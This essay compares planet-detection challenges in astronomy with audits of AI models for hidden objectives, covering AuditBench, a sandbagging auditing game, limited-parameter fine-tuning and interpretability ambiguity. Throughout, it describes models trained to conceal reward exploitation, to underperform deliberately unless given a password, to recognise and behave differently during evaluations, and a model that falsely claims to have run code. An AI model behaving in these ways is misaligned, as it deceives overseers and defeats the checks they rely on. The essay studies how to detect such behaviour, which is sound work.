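The teams received 14 usable systems, ten from the simulation and four from real HARPS observations. The planets had semi-amplitudes between 0.16 and 5.85 metres per second, and three of the simulated systems had no planets at all. Dumusque, Borsa and colleagues (2016), in *Radial-Velocity Fitting Challenge. II*, compared the teams' answers with the truth. They measured the strength of each planet's signal by

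K/N = (semi-amplitude / scatter of the velocities) × √(number of observations)

They calculated the scatter after removing slow drifts and the star's magnetic cycle. In one system, with 492 observations and a scatter of 2.93 metres per second, a planet with a signal of 1 metre per second would have a K/N of 7.6. If the noise were independent from one observation to the next, a K/N of 7.5 would put the signal 5.3 standard errors above zero, and few teams would miss it. But stellar activity makes the noise correlated, and many teams missed such planets.

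Only five teams had time to analyse all 14 systems:

| Team | Method | Planets above 7.5 announced (of 18) | Planets below 7.5 announced (of 30) | False planets above 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuomi | Correlated noise, fitted together with the activity indicators | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Torino | Gaussian process based on calcium emission | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Brera | Filtering out frequencies found in the indicators | 7 | 1 | 9 |
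| IMCCE (Paris) | Searching for all the signals at once | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hatzes | Subtracting one sine wave after another | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The table counts only the signals a team would have published. Some of these had the wrong period or size, including three of Hatzes's four weak planets. No team confidently recovered a planet with a K/N below 5.

Dumusque and colleagues conclude that 7.5 is a safe threshold, above which several methods recover 80 to 90% of planets. That range holds for the first five systems, which more teams analysed, and counts signals that the teams noticed but would not have published. Over all 14 systems, the best team noticed 83% of the planets above the threshold and would have published 61%. The threshold came from these results, so the same data can't confirm it.

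The most successful team, led by Mikko Tuomi, accepted a planet only if the Bayes factor exceeded 10,000, instead of the usual 150. The team expected its list of models to be incomplete. In earlier work with two spectrographs, signals below this limit in one instrument's data were often not confirmed when the other's data were added. The team still found more planets than its rivals, probably because it also described the noise better. Even with the strict limit, it reported a false planet in one of the three empty systems.

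Rotation caused many of the mistakes. In 20 to 45% of cases, depending on the team, the reported rotation period was a simple fraction of the true one. A team that thinks a star rotates in 12.5 days, when it takes 25, may mistake activity at 25 days for a planet. Five of Torino's six false planets in the table were at the star's rotation period, and in three of those cases the team had identified that period correctly. Torino also made the opposite mistake, dismissing a planet's 20-day signal as activity because the star rotated in 25 days.

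The test also exposed an ordinary software error by the Oxford team, which included two of the astronomers behind *Ghost in the time series*, the paper that explained away Alpha Centauri Bb. Their program removed slow trends before the analysis, which also removed the signals of every planet with a period longer than a couple of months. They might never have noticed the error with data from a real star.

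One of the real systems was Alpha Centauri B, with the observations in reverse order so that the teams wouldn't recognise it. None of them found the 3.24-day planet, although Tuomi's team found a simulated planet of similar strength around a simulated star. Dumusque had announced the 3.24-day planet himself, but he and his colleagues accept that it may be spurious. The contest is only weak evidence for that, because Tuomi's team could easily have missed a real planet of this strength. The planet's K/N would have been 5.7, and the team announced only four of the 30 planets below 7.5.

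### Audits without clean models

Model organisms, which are AI models deliberately trained to behave in a particular way, are the counterpart of planted planets. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then tried to identify the hidden objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The exercise included no clean models, so a team could name the wrong objective but could not report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

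Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and they planted each behaviour in four ways. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor and investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After every investigation it made ten guesses, and a third model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour.

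| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus text completion with many generated inputs | 58.0% |
| The same, plus sampling of user messages with many generated inputs | 53.2% |
| The same, plus prefilled answers with many generated inputs | 51.6% |
| The same, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| The same, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

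In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a question. In user-message sampling, it writes what the user might say next, and prefilling lets the auditor choose the first words of the target's reply. These tools helped only when an additional model generated a wide range of inputs for them. Without that model, success stayed at about 35%, and in two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the auditor never used it.

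Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. Some targets learned it from documents describing the behaviour, and others from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also used two kinds of further training to discourage confessions. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination, which used documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which used conversations. On the hardest combination, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% on the easiest combination. This would be expected if text completion works partly by making a model reproduce its training text, but an auditor can't assume that a natural behaviour came from such documents.

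Tools that examine activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group and made little difference or did harm in the others. With sparse autoencoders, the auditor identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them, after seeing features related to AI governance. The figure was 14 or 15 with three other tools. In another case, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests, a good clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

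Some tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults. After reading Petri's transcripts, the auditor often tested for self-preservation, a hypothesis it almost never raised on its own.

The success rate doesn't count such errors, because an audit can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an auditor would accuse a clean one. An auditor who always guessed "it flatters users" and "it promotes itself" would be right about two of the 14 behaviours without investigating anything. AuditBench is useful for comparing tools, but a developer can't judge from a 58% success rate how seriously to take an accusation.

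### Five models, two of them sandbagging

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), an audit that did include clean models. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. These two did better when their input contained a password, which proved that they had the ability. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them. It could compare each model with a small reference model that it knew to be clean.

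In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each clean one no more than 50%, and present understandable evidence for its accusations.

| Model | What it was | Probability given in phase one | Probability given in phase two |
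|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on computer-security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Clean, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only Oak correctly in the first phase. It accused all three clean models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for release. Training allowed it to catch Cedar and clear Maple, but it also dropped its correct accusation against Oak, which left two of five right. (Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities in order to meet the winning conditions.)

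The reasons for the mistakes are more informative than the error rates, because five models are too few to estimate those rates. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time.

Most of the accusations in the first phase came from prompting. The blue team tried many prompts on each model and looked for unexpected improvements, reasoning that a sandbagging model would have more room to improve. But clean models also improved, sometimes after a prompt unrelated to the task. Each responded to different prompts, so comparing models with the reference model misled the team. Cedar improved less than some of the clean models did.

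Reading transcripts also produced false alarms. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious, since a score so close to half might be deliberate. Yew was in effect a null test, since it was the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team still thought it was 95% likely to be sandbagging, because they expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable.

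Deception probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the best evidence in the first phase. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tasks, but the team didn't trust them enough to accuse it. This caution was justified because the probes were also confounded by Baobab's double negatives and its habit of repeating multiple-choice options. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. The team had more success with a check in which they asked each model to underperform on purpose and looked at whether its probe score rose. Oak's score didn't rise, so they ignored that probe, and later analysis showed they were right to do so.

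The blue team did much better in an earlier trial game, in which the sandbagging models were simpler and the clean models had no odd habits. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, had some suspicion of the other and accused none of the three clean ones. False accusations rose from none of three to three of three when the red team made both kinds of model harder to classify, so a false-positive rate means little without a description of the clean models.

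### Revealing an ability or teaching it

In the second phase, the blue team trained four of the five models on a single correct answer to a test and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's gains were large and closely followed how much it had been sandbagging on each task. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train any model on the security puzzles. Later analysis showed that this extra training would probably have reduced the team's suspicion of Yew and exposed Oak.

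A model's score can rise after training for three reasons. The model may have been sandbagging, it may have been underperforming for an innocent reason, such as misunderstanding the answer format, or the training may have taught it something new. Fine-tuning on very few examples is meant to rule out the third, but it didn't in one of the audit's tests, noughts and crosses against a program that always played the same way. After seeing one successful game, a model could copy the moves, and in most cases its score rose to nearly 100%, whether or not it had been sandbagging.

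The causes can be mixed, as they were for Oak. Its score on the security puzzles rose by about 35 percentage points after training on one example, but by only 13 when the researchers supplied the password. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than removing the planted behaviour. An auditor without the password would have correctly concluded that Oak was sandbagging, but would have greatly overestimated the extent.

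The obvious control is to train a clean model in the same way. The reference model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning questions, so Baobab's 10-point gain on the science test was weak evidence that it had a planted behaviour. The blue team had also picked each model's best-scoring stage of training, which tends to exaggerate gains when scores fluctuate.

They tried to distinguish a hidden ability from a newly taught skill by training on one task and testing on another. A hidden ability might reappear on every task, while a new skill might stay with the task that taught it. Neither expectation held. Training on a programming example raised the reference model's score on the reasoning questions as much as training on a reasoning example did. Oak sandbagged on only one kind of task, and training on other kinds didn't improve its score on that one.

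Training on one example of a task restored both sandbagging models' full performance on it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't detect it. This gives a fairer measure of what a model can do but doesn't settle whether the model was hiding anything.

### How little training is enough

Limited-parameter fine-tuning turns the amount of training into the measurement. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published in November, start from the idea that a model should relearn a behaviour it already has more easily than it learns a new one. The auditor collects blatant examples of the behaviour she suspects and trains the model on them, but updates only a random fraction p of the weights that such training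 would normally change. She then calculates

recovered share = behaviour score after training a fraction p / behaviour score after training all of them

If p is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, every model does. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25%.

The recovered share means little by itself, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. The auditor therefore needs a control, either a model without the behaviour or a behaviour that the suspect model doesn't have. Kane and colleagues trained five pairs of small models, with a hidden behaviour in one model of each pair. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models within the pairs, but in every pair the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster. The controls had been trained to respond well in exactly the situations where the others misbehaved. This may have made the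 test easier, since some of the difference in speed could come from the controls' resistance to learning the behaviour.

When they removed the control models and trained each of the five models on all five behaviours, four clearly learned their own behaviour most readily. The exception was the model that left long tasks unfinished.

They also tested versions of Qwen3-14B with AuditBench's planted behaviours against the original model. They first screened 13 of these models using preregistered criteria. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and to do so more often than the original by over 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Only seven passed. The method distinguished all seven from the original, using examples related to the planted behaviour but not identical to it. For the model that was sceptical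 of AI regulation, for instance, the examples argued for releasing powerful AI quickly and dismissed safety reviews.

The screen makes sense, because a method can't miss a behaviour that isn't there. But it meant the method was tested only on strong signals, as if the radial-velocity contest had counted only planets above 7.5. The six models that failed the screen included the one that subtly favours Russia, so nobody knows whether the method can find that kind of bias. Seven successes out of seven are also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 35%. And since all seven comparisons used the same clean model, they provide almost no evidence about false alarms.

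Kane and colleagues state that they haven't established the method's false-positive or false-negative rate, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before she can test for it, and she can't tell from a positive result what triggers the behaviour. They also tested few behaviours. An auditor who tested hundreds, each at several values of p, would need to correct for multiple comparisons.

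### Whose secret word?

An October 2026 study found a way to measure false alarms without training any clean models. It tested natural-language autoencoders, in which one network describes a model's activations in words and another is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description. Researchers train the two together so that the description preserves as much information as possible.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied these autoencoders to fine-tuned models. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the autoencoder's first network describe the difference. Each of four original models had 20 fine-tuned versions, each concealing a different secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf". The researchers counted how often the descriptions of each version mentioned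 its own word and how often the other 19 words appeared. Each original model therefore gives 380 pairings of a version with another version's word, and any mention in these pairings is a false alarm. All the versions had the same kind of training.

Most secret words appeared considerably more often in the tool's descriptions of the model hiding them than in its descriptions of the other models. The main exception was "book", which the tool mentioned frequently for every model. The same was true of "song" to a lesser extent. Without the comparison between models, the model hiding "book" would have looked like one of the tool's best successes.

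Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the autoencoder further, with a reward for naming the secret words of six of the models. For seven models not used for training or tuning, descriptions based on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. They mentioned each wrong word less than 2% of the time in most cases. On Gemma-3-12B, the rate for the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

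For Qwen, the ratio between the two rates is at least 18 for most words. If an auditor knew that a model was hiding one of 20 words, each equally likely, a description containing "leaf" would raise the probability that the hidden word is "leaf" from 5% to about 49%. A real auditor has no such list, and each description contains many other words that she might pick instead.

Researchers could do the same count for AuditBench. They could check how often the ten guesses about a flattering model match the behaviour of the model that invents citations, and repeat this for every pair of models. They would then know how much of the 35.5% success rate comes from guesses that the auditor makes about any model.

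### From planted signals to natural ones

Dumusque and colleagues could check whether success on simulated stars carried over to real ones, because three of the real datasets had a simulated counterpart. The simulated data were slightly harder. In one pair, three teams detected a planet with a 15-day orbit in the real star's data (though one of them then rejected it), and none found it in the simulated data. In another, teams announced two false planets around the simulated star and none around the real one. Three pairs aren't many, but they suggest that the simulated data didn't make the methods look better than they are. A planted planet changes the velocities exactly as a real one would, so the simulations had to imitate only the star.

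Planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones so closely. AuditBench's results varied by more than a factor of two depending on how the researchers planted the same 14 behaviours, and nobody knows which method best resembles the way natural behaviours arise. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models are too easy to audit. They cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in its activations. A tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training might not leave such traces.

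The sandbagging models could make detection look harder or easier than it would be with natural sandbaggers. The red team trained them to underperform automatically, whereas a natural sandbagger might have to reason about when to underperform and reveal this in what it writes. It might also resist the kind of training that quickly restored Cedar's abilities. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that one correct example will be enough for future models.

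Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, and it learned to do this with a smaller fraction of its weights trained than two control models needed. It also learned this behaviour more easily than answering in Greek or mentioning birds in nearly every sentence. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes produces false claims that it has run code. With 5% of the weights trained, its recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

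This is better evidence about natural behaviours than any number of planted ones, but it has two weaknesses. Safety training probably suppresses drug recommendations more strongly than false claims about running code, so Qwen may have resisted the control behaviours for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested. Both natural behaviours were also known from other methods, so finding them again is like testing a new spectrograph on 51 Pegasi, whose planet astronomers found early partly because its signal is so strong.

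## Where the comparison between stars and AI models fails

Most of the checks astronomers use have some counterpart for AI models. But how well these checks work depends partly on what stars and planets are like, and AI models differ in ways that weaken some and strengthen others.

### A planet has a definite form

Gravity fixes the shape of a planet's signal. Once an astronomer has fitted the six numbers that describe the orbit, she can predict the star's velocity on any later night. The claim of a planet at HD 26965 failed partly because the signal was about two weeks out of phase with the predicted orbit.

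A concept has no agreed form, so a claim about one is harder to refute. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. (A neuron is one of a network's basic units.) Researchers long took it as evidence that one neuron can detect two unrelated things. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that he and others had misread such cases. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Measuring the network cannot settle whether "V shape" counts as one concept.

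Claims about objectives are even less specific. An assistant with a hidden objective of promoting a brand might recommend it to everyone, or only to rich customers, or only when no other brand is cheaper, so almost any odd result will seem to support the claim. This is a weakness of AI audits, but an auditor can reduce it by stating a prediction before she looks, for example that the assistant will recommend the brand to more than half of the customers who say they dislike it. Planted behaviours are more definite because somebody wrote the training examples, which is another reason to expect natural ones to be harder to find.

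### Models can react to being tested

Searching for planets doesn't affect a star's spots. Kepler's upside-down data were a fair test because the noise in them also couldn't depend on whether anyone was searching it.

Unlike a star, an AI model receives the test as its input. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already recognise evaluations, behave differently during them and match the performance of weaker systems. A method may therefore be less sensitive than measured for the models that auditors worry about most. In the sandbagging audit, models that the red team had trained to copy a real weaker model's answers were harder to detect than those it had trained from instructions to underperform.

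A similar problem can arise without any reaction by the model if developers select models that pass a detector, whereas no one selects planets for evading spectrographs. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, all with the same bad behaviour, and releases one that passes. If the detector catches each version 80% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one will pass is 89%.

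If a model behaves differently when a request looks like a test, the auditor can at least measure the difference, and she then knows not to rely on the test results.

### Models can be copied, but only by those who have them

Auditors have a great advantage over astronomers because they can copy, rerun and alter the model they study. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes neural networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", and argues that this should make them easier to understand. Astronomers took three and a half years to collect 459 velocity measurements of Alpha Centauri B. An auditor could run a small model 459 times in an afternoon, changing one word or one neuron each time, and use the results to design better tests for the next day.

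A researcher can describe one model's behaviour very precisely from a million conversations with it, but those conversations still count as a single case if she wants to know how many models have hidden objectives.

She also needs access to the weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the methods from the recent neuron research work on the labs' models with non-public architectures, but expects at least some of the methods to carry over.

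### Missing base rates and short deadlines

Planet surveys have produced thousands of confirmed planets and many documented failures, so astronomers can work out how common each kind is. No such record exists for hidden objectives in AI models.

Astronomers can also wait. The reported planet at HD 26965 remained in the literature for six years before better data showed it was a false positive, and the delay did little harm. A developer often has to decide within weeks whether to release a model, and a newer model may replace it a few months later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that AI is advancing faster than researchers' ability to interpret it.

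The short time before a model is retired matters less than a similar deadline would in astronomy, because new data on a model are quick to collect. The slow parts are designing controls and arguing about alternative explanations. A check that finishes after the model is retired comes too late for the original decision, but it can still be useful because the model's successor may share its training data and methods.

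### When several explanations fit the same network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. A planet's mass isn't identifiable from radial velocity alone, because those data can't separate the mass from the tilt of the orbit. Astronomers can manage this ambiguity because they know exactly which quantities they can't separate and which other measurements would separate them.

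The problem is worse for explanations of neural networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

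An even smaller network, invented for illustration, shows how this can happen. Call the inputs a and b, and let

neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = 2(a + b) − 1, or zero if that is negative

output = 3 × neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

To read the neurons as logic gates, a researcher has to choose a threshold for counting each one as "on". With thresholds of 0.5 for neuron 1 and 2 for neuron 2, neuron 1 is on when at least one input is 1, and neuron 2 is on when both are. The output is then on when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. With thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5, the neurons swap roles, and this reading also gives the right output for every input.

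In this network, an intervention can show which account is right. One test is to give the network a single 1 and then raise neuron 1 from 1 to 2. The output should stay on under the first account, because neuron 1 was already on, but switch off under the second. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, so it stays on and the first account is right.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, then took two different XOR algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 placements that passed every intervention, so the interventions did not show which algorithm the network was using.

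The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. But networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, and a language model learns far more than four, so the counts can't be extrapolated to large models. The test closest to realistic conditions used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the difficulty might disappear in large models, but think that anyone who believes it does should explain why.

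In their later dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues separate two easily confused questions: what removing a component does, and whether the mechanism is located in that component. The first has one right answer because the researcher has specified both the network and the change, but the second may not, because another pathway could be sufficient on its own. They regard this kind of ambiguity as the root of the field's false discoveries, since a spurious explanation is more likely to fit when a method has more explanations to choose from.

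### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because neurons like the cat-and-car one seemed hopeless to interpret. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Several groups challenged this in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with an autoencoder's features.

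In preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Better tools and newer models may explain much of that rise, but the definition of a job matters too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with an offshoot, but a stricter judge might count two. He acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes.

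The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more convincing because it tests its descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. AI agents wrote the descriptions for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model that saw only a neuron's description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would be hard to do from a wrong description. When the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

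Comparing against random text is an easy test, though. A description that said only "American geography" would do well on a neuron that responds to Colorado, and a harder test would include passages about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really have several meanings.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still do unrelated things on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, so anyone who had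 named the neuron from its inputs would have missed this simple effect on the output.

The critics mostly object to the conclusion that models are now easy to understand. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be right, because someone can know what nearly every word in a contract means without knowing what the contract commits her to.

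The comparison also fails on the number of neurons one has to read. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

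These findings narrow the identifiability problem. A model's neurons are the same whoever studies them, whereas two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed may share less than a third of their features. If neurons are good enough units, researchers no longer have to choose among rival sets of features. But the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network already used single neurons as their units. Each explanation gave every neuron a clear meaning, yet the meanings and the way they fitted together differed between explanations. A hidden objective would probably depend on the way many neurons work together, which remains ambiguous.

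Neurons may still be useful in an audit before anyone resolves this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2 (2026)*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison needs an original model without the behaviour, so it is unlikely to reveal behaviours that arose before fine-tuning.

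### How strict should the standard be?

Méloux and colleagues want interpretability to become a branch of statistical inference. A researcher would state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation she will consider and how she will measure error. These choices would make the best explanation an objective matter, and she would report every explanation that the data allow instead of a favourite. If 45,543 explanations fit, readers would learn that, where at present they might see one persuasive diagram. However, statistics can't supply an alternative that nobody has listed, which is how the supposed planet at HD 26965 could have an enormous Bayes factor.

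A more relaxed view is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. Physicists already treat mechanics this way. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. If two explanations of a network give the same predictions about everything it will do, a safety team loses little by not knowing which is true.

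Accounts that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on untested ones, though, which is where a hidden behaviour appears. Predictive success can also be uninformative. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives the example of a description that represents every state of a physical system as zero. It predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed a standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Researchers therefore have to specify in the test what is worth predicting. Méloux and colleagues accept this and favour the practical view themselves, so the two positions are closer than they sound. A researcher can choose her purpose freely and then use strict statistics to test whether the explanation serves it.

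The argument for stricter controls applies especially to research on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They warned against reading human traits into behaviour and relying on striking anecdotes. In the best-known ape study, Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee he had taught to sign, and found that much of the signing imitated what the trainers had just signed. When a model appears to plot, the prompt may likewise explain much of its behaviour. The natural control is to run the same scenario without any reason to deceive and count how often the model still does.

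Researchers who build such scenarios can fairly reply that one well-documented case is enough to show that a model can scheme. But one case doesn't show how often models scheme in ordinary use, and a claim about that needs the controls. Ignoring every warning until the controls are complete would also be reckless, so some people argue that safety screening should tolerate false alarms.

### When to act on an unconfirmed claim

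How many false alarms to tolerate depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous behaviour, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the developer acts, for example by delaying the release, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C_fa. If she doesn't act, it is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa

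and solving for p gives

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the signal is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Astronomers ask for 99% before they validate a planet, but they are deciding only whether to believe it exists.

The threshold also makes ignorance of the base rate easier to live with. Take the test from the start of the report, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate:

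| Base rate | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result | Decision at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% | Release either way |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | Act only if positive |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% | Act only if positive |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% | Act either way |

A positive result justifies action if the base rate is above about one in 800. The accusation would be 99% certain only if the base rate were above 86%. Two auditors who put the base rate at 1% and 5% would give the accusation a 14% and a 46% chance of being right, but both would act on it because both estimates are above one in 800.

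The last row shows a limit of the argument. Once the base rate passes about 9%, even a negative result leaves the risk above 2%, so the test can't change the decision, and the developer needs a better test.

False alarms also add up over many tests. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate, 64% of clean models will fail at least one. A rule that stops a release after any failure would soon stop most releases, and people would learn to ignore it. The factor of 50 is also a guess, and the formula assumes that a delay prevents all of the harm. If it prevented only a fifth, the threshold would rise from 2% to 9%.

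It is sensible to match the action to the strength of the evidence. If an extra week of testing is a thousandth as bad as missing a real problem, it is worthwhile when the probability of a problem is above 0.1%. Cancelling a model might be a fifth as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 17%. Training a model on the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging, as Taylor and colleagues recommend, takes little enough effort to do without first concluding that the model is sandbagging.

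A company that can report only "confirmed" or "nothing found" has no good way to describe a 14% chance that a behaviour is real. It must either ignore a risk seven times its own threshold or announce a finding that is probably false. Astronomers would call it a candidate. Thousands of TESS signals have this status, which justifies telescope time without claiming that the planet exists. A candidate behaviour could justify a delay or restricted access in the same way, as long as the report names the remaining explanations and the test that would decide between them.

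Labelling behaviours as candidates would also help supply the missing base rates. Santerne and colleagues followed up all 129 giant-planet candidates in one Kepler sample and published the failures along with the planets, so astronomers know that about half of that group were false. If developers published what became of each candidate behaviour, auditors would eventually have similar figures. Without that follow-up, awkward results could be left as candidates indefinitely.

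### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

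A developer can count a model's deceptive answers and unauthorised actions, and compare the totals with an earlier model's, without a theory of the model's objectives. This avoids most of the difficulty of defining an objective and deciding which explanation of the network is correct. Tests for these behaviours can still produce false positives, so to judge how strong the evidence was, an outsider would need to know how often the tests fail a model that behaves well in ordinary use.

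OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is weak evidence that the model was dangerous. If OpenAI thought missing a serious problem would be 50 times as bad as a delay, it should have shelved the model even at a 3% chance of one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the delay was fairly short.

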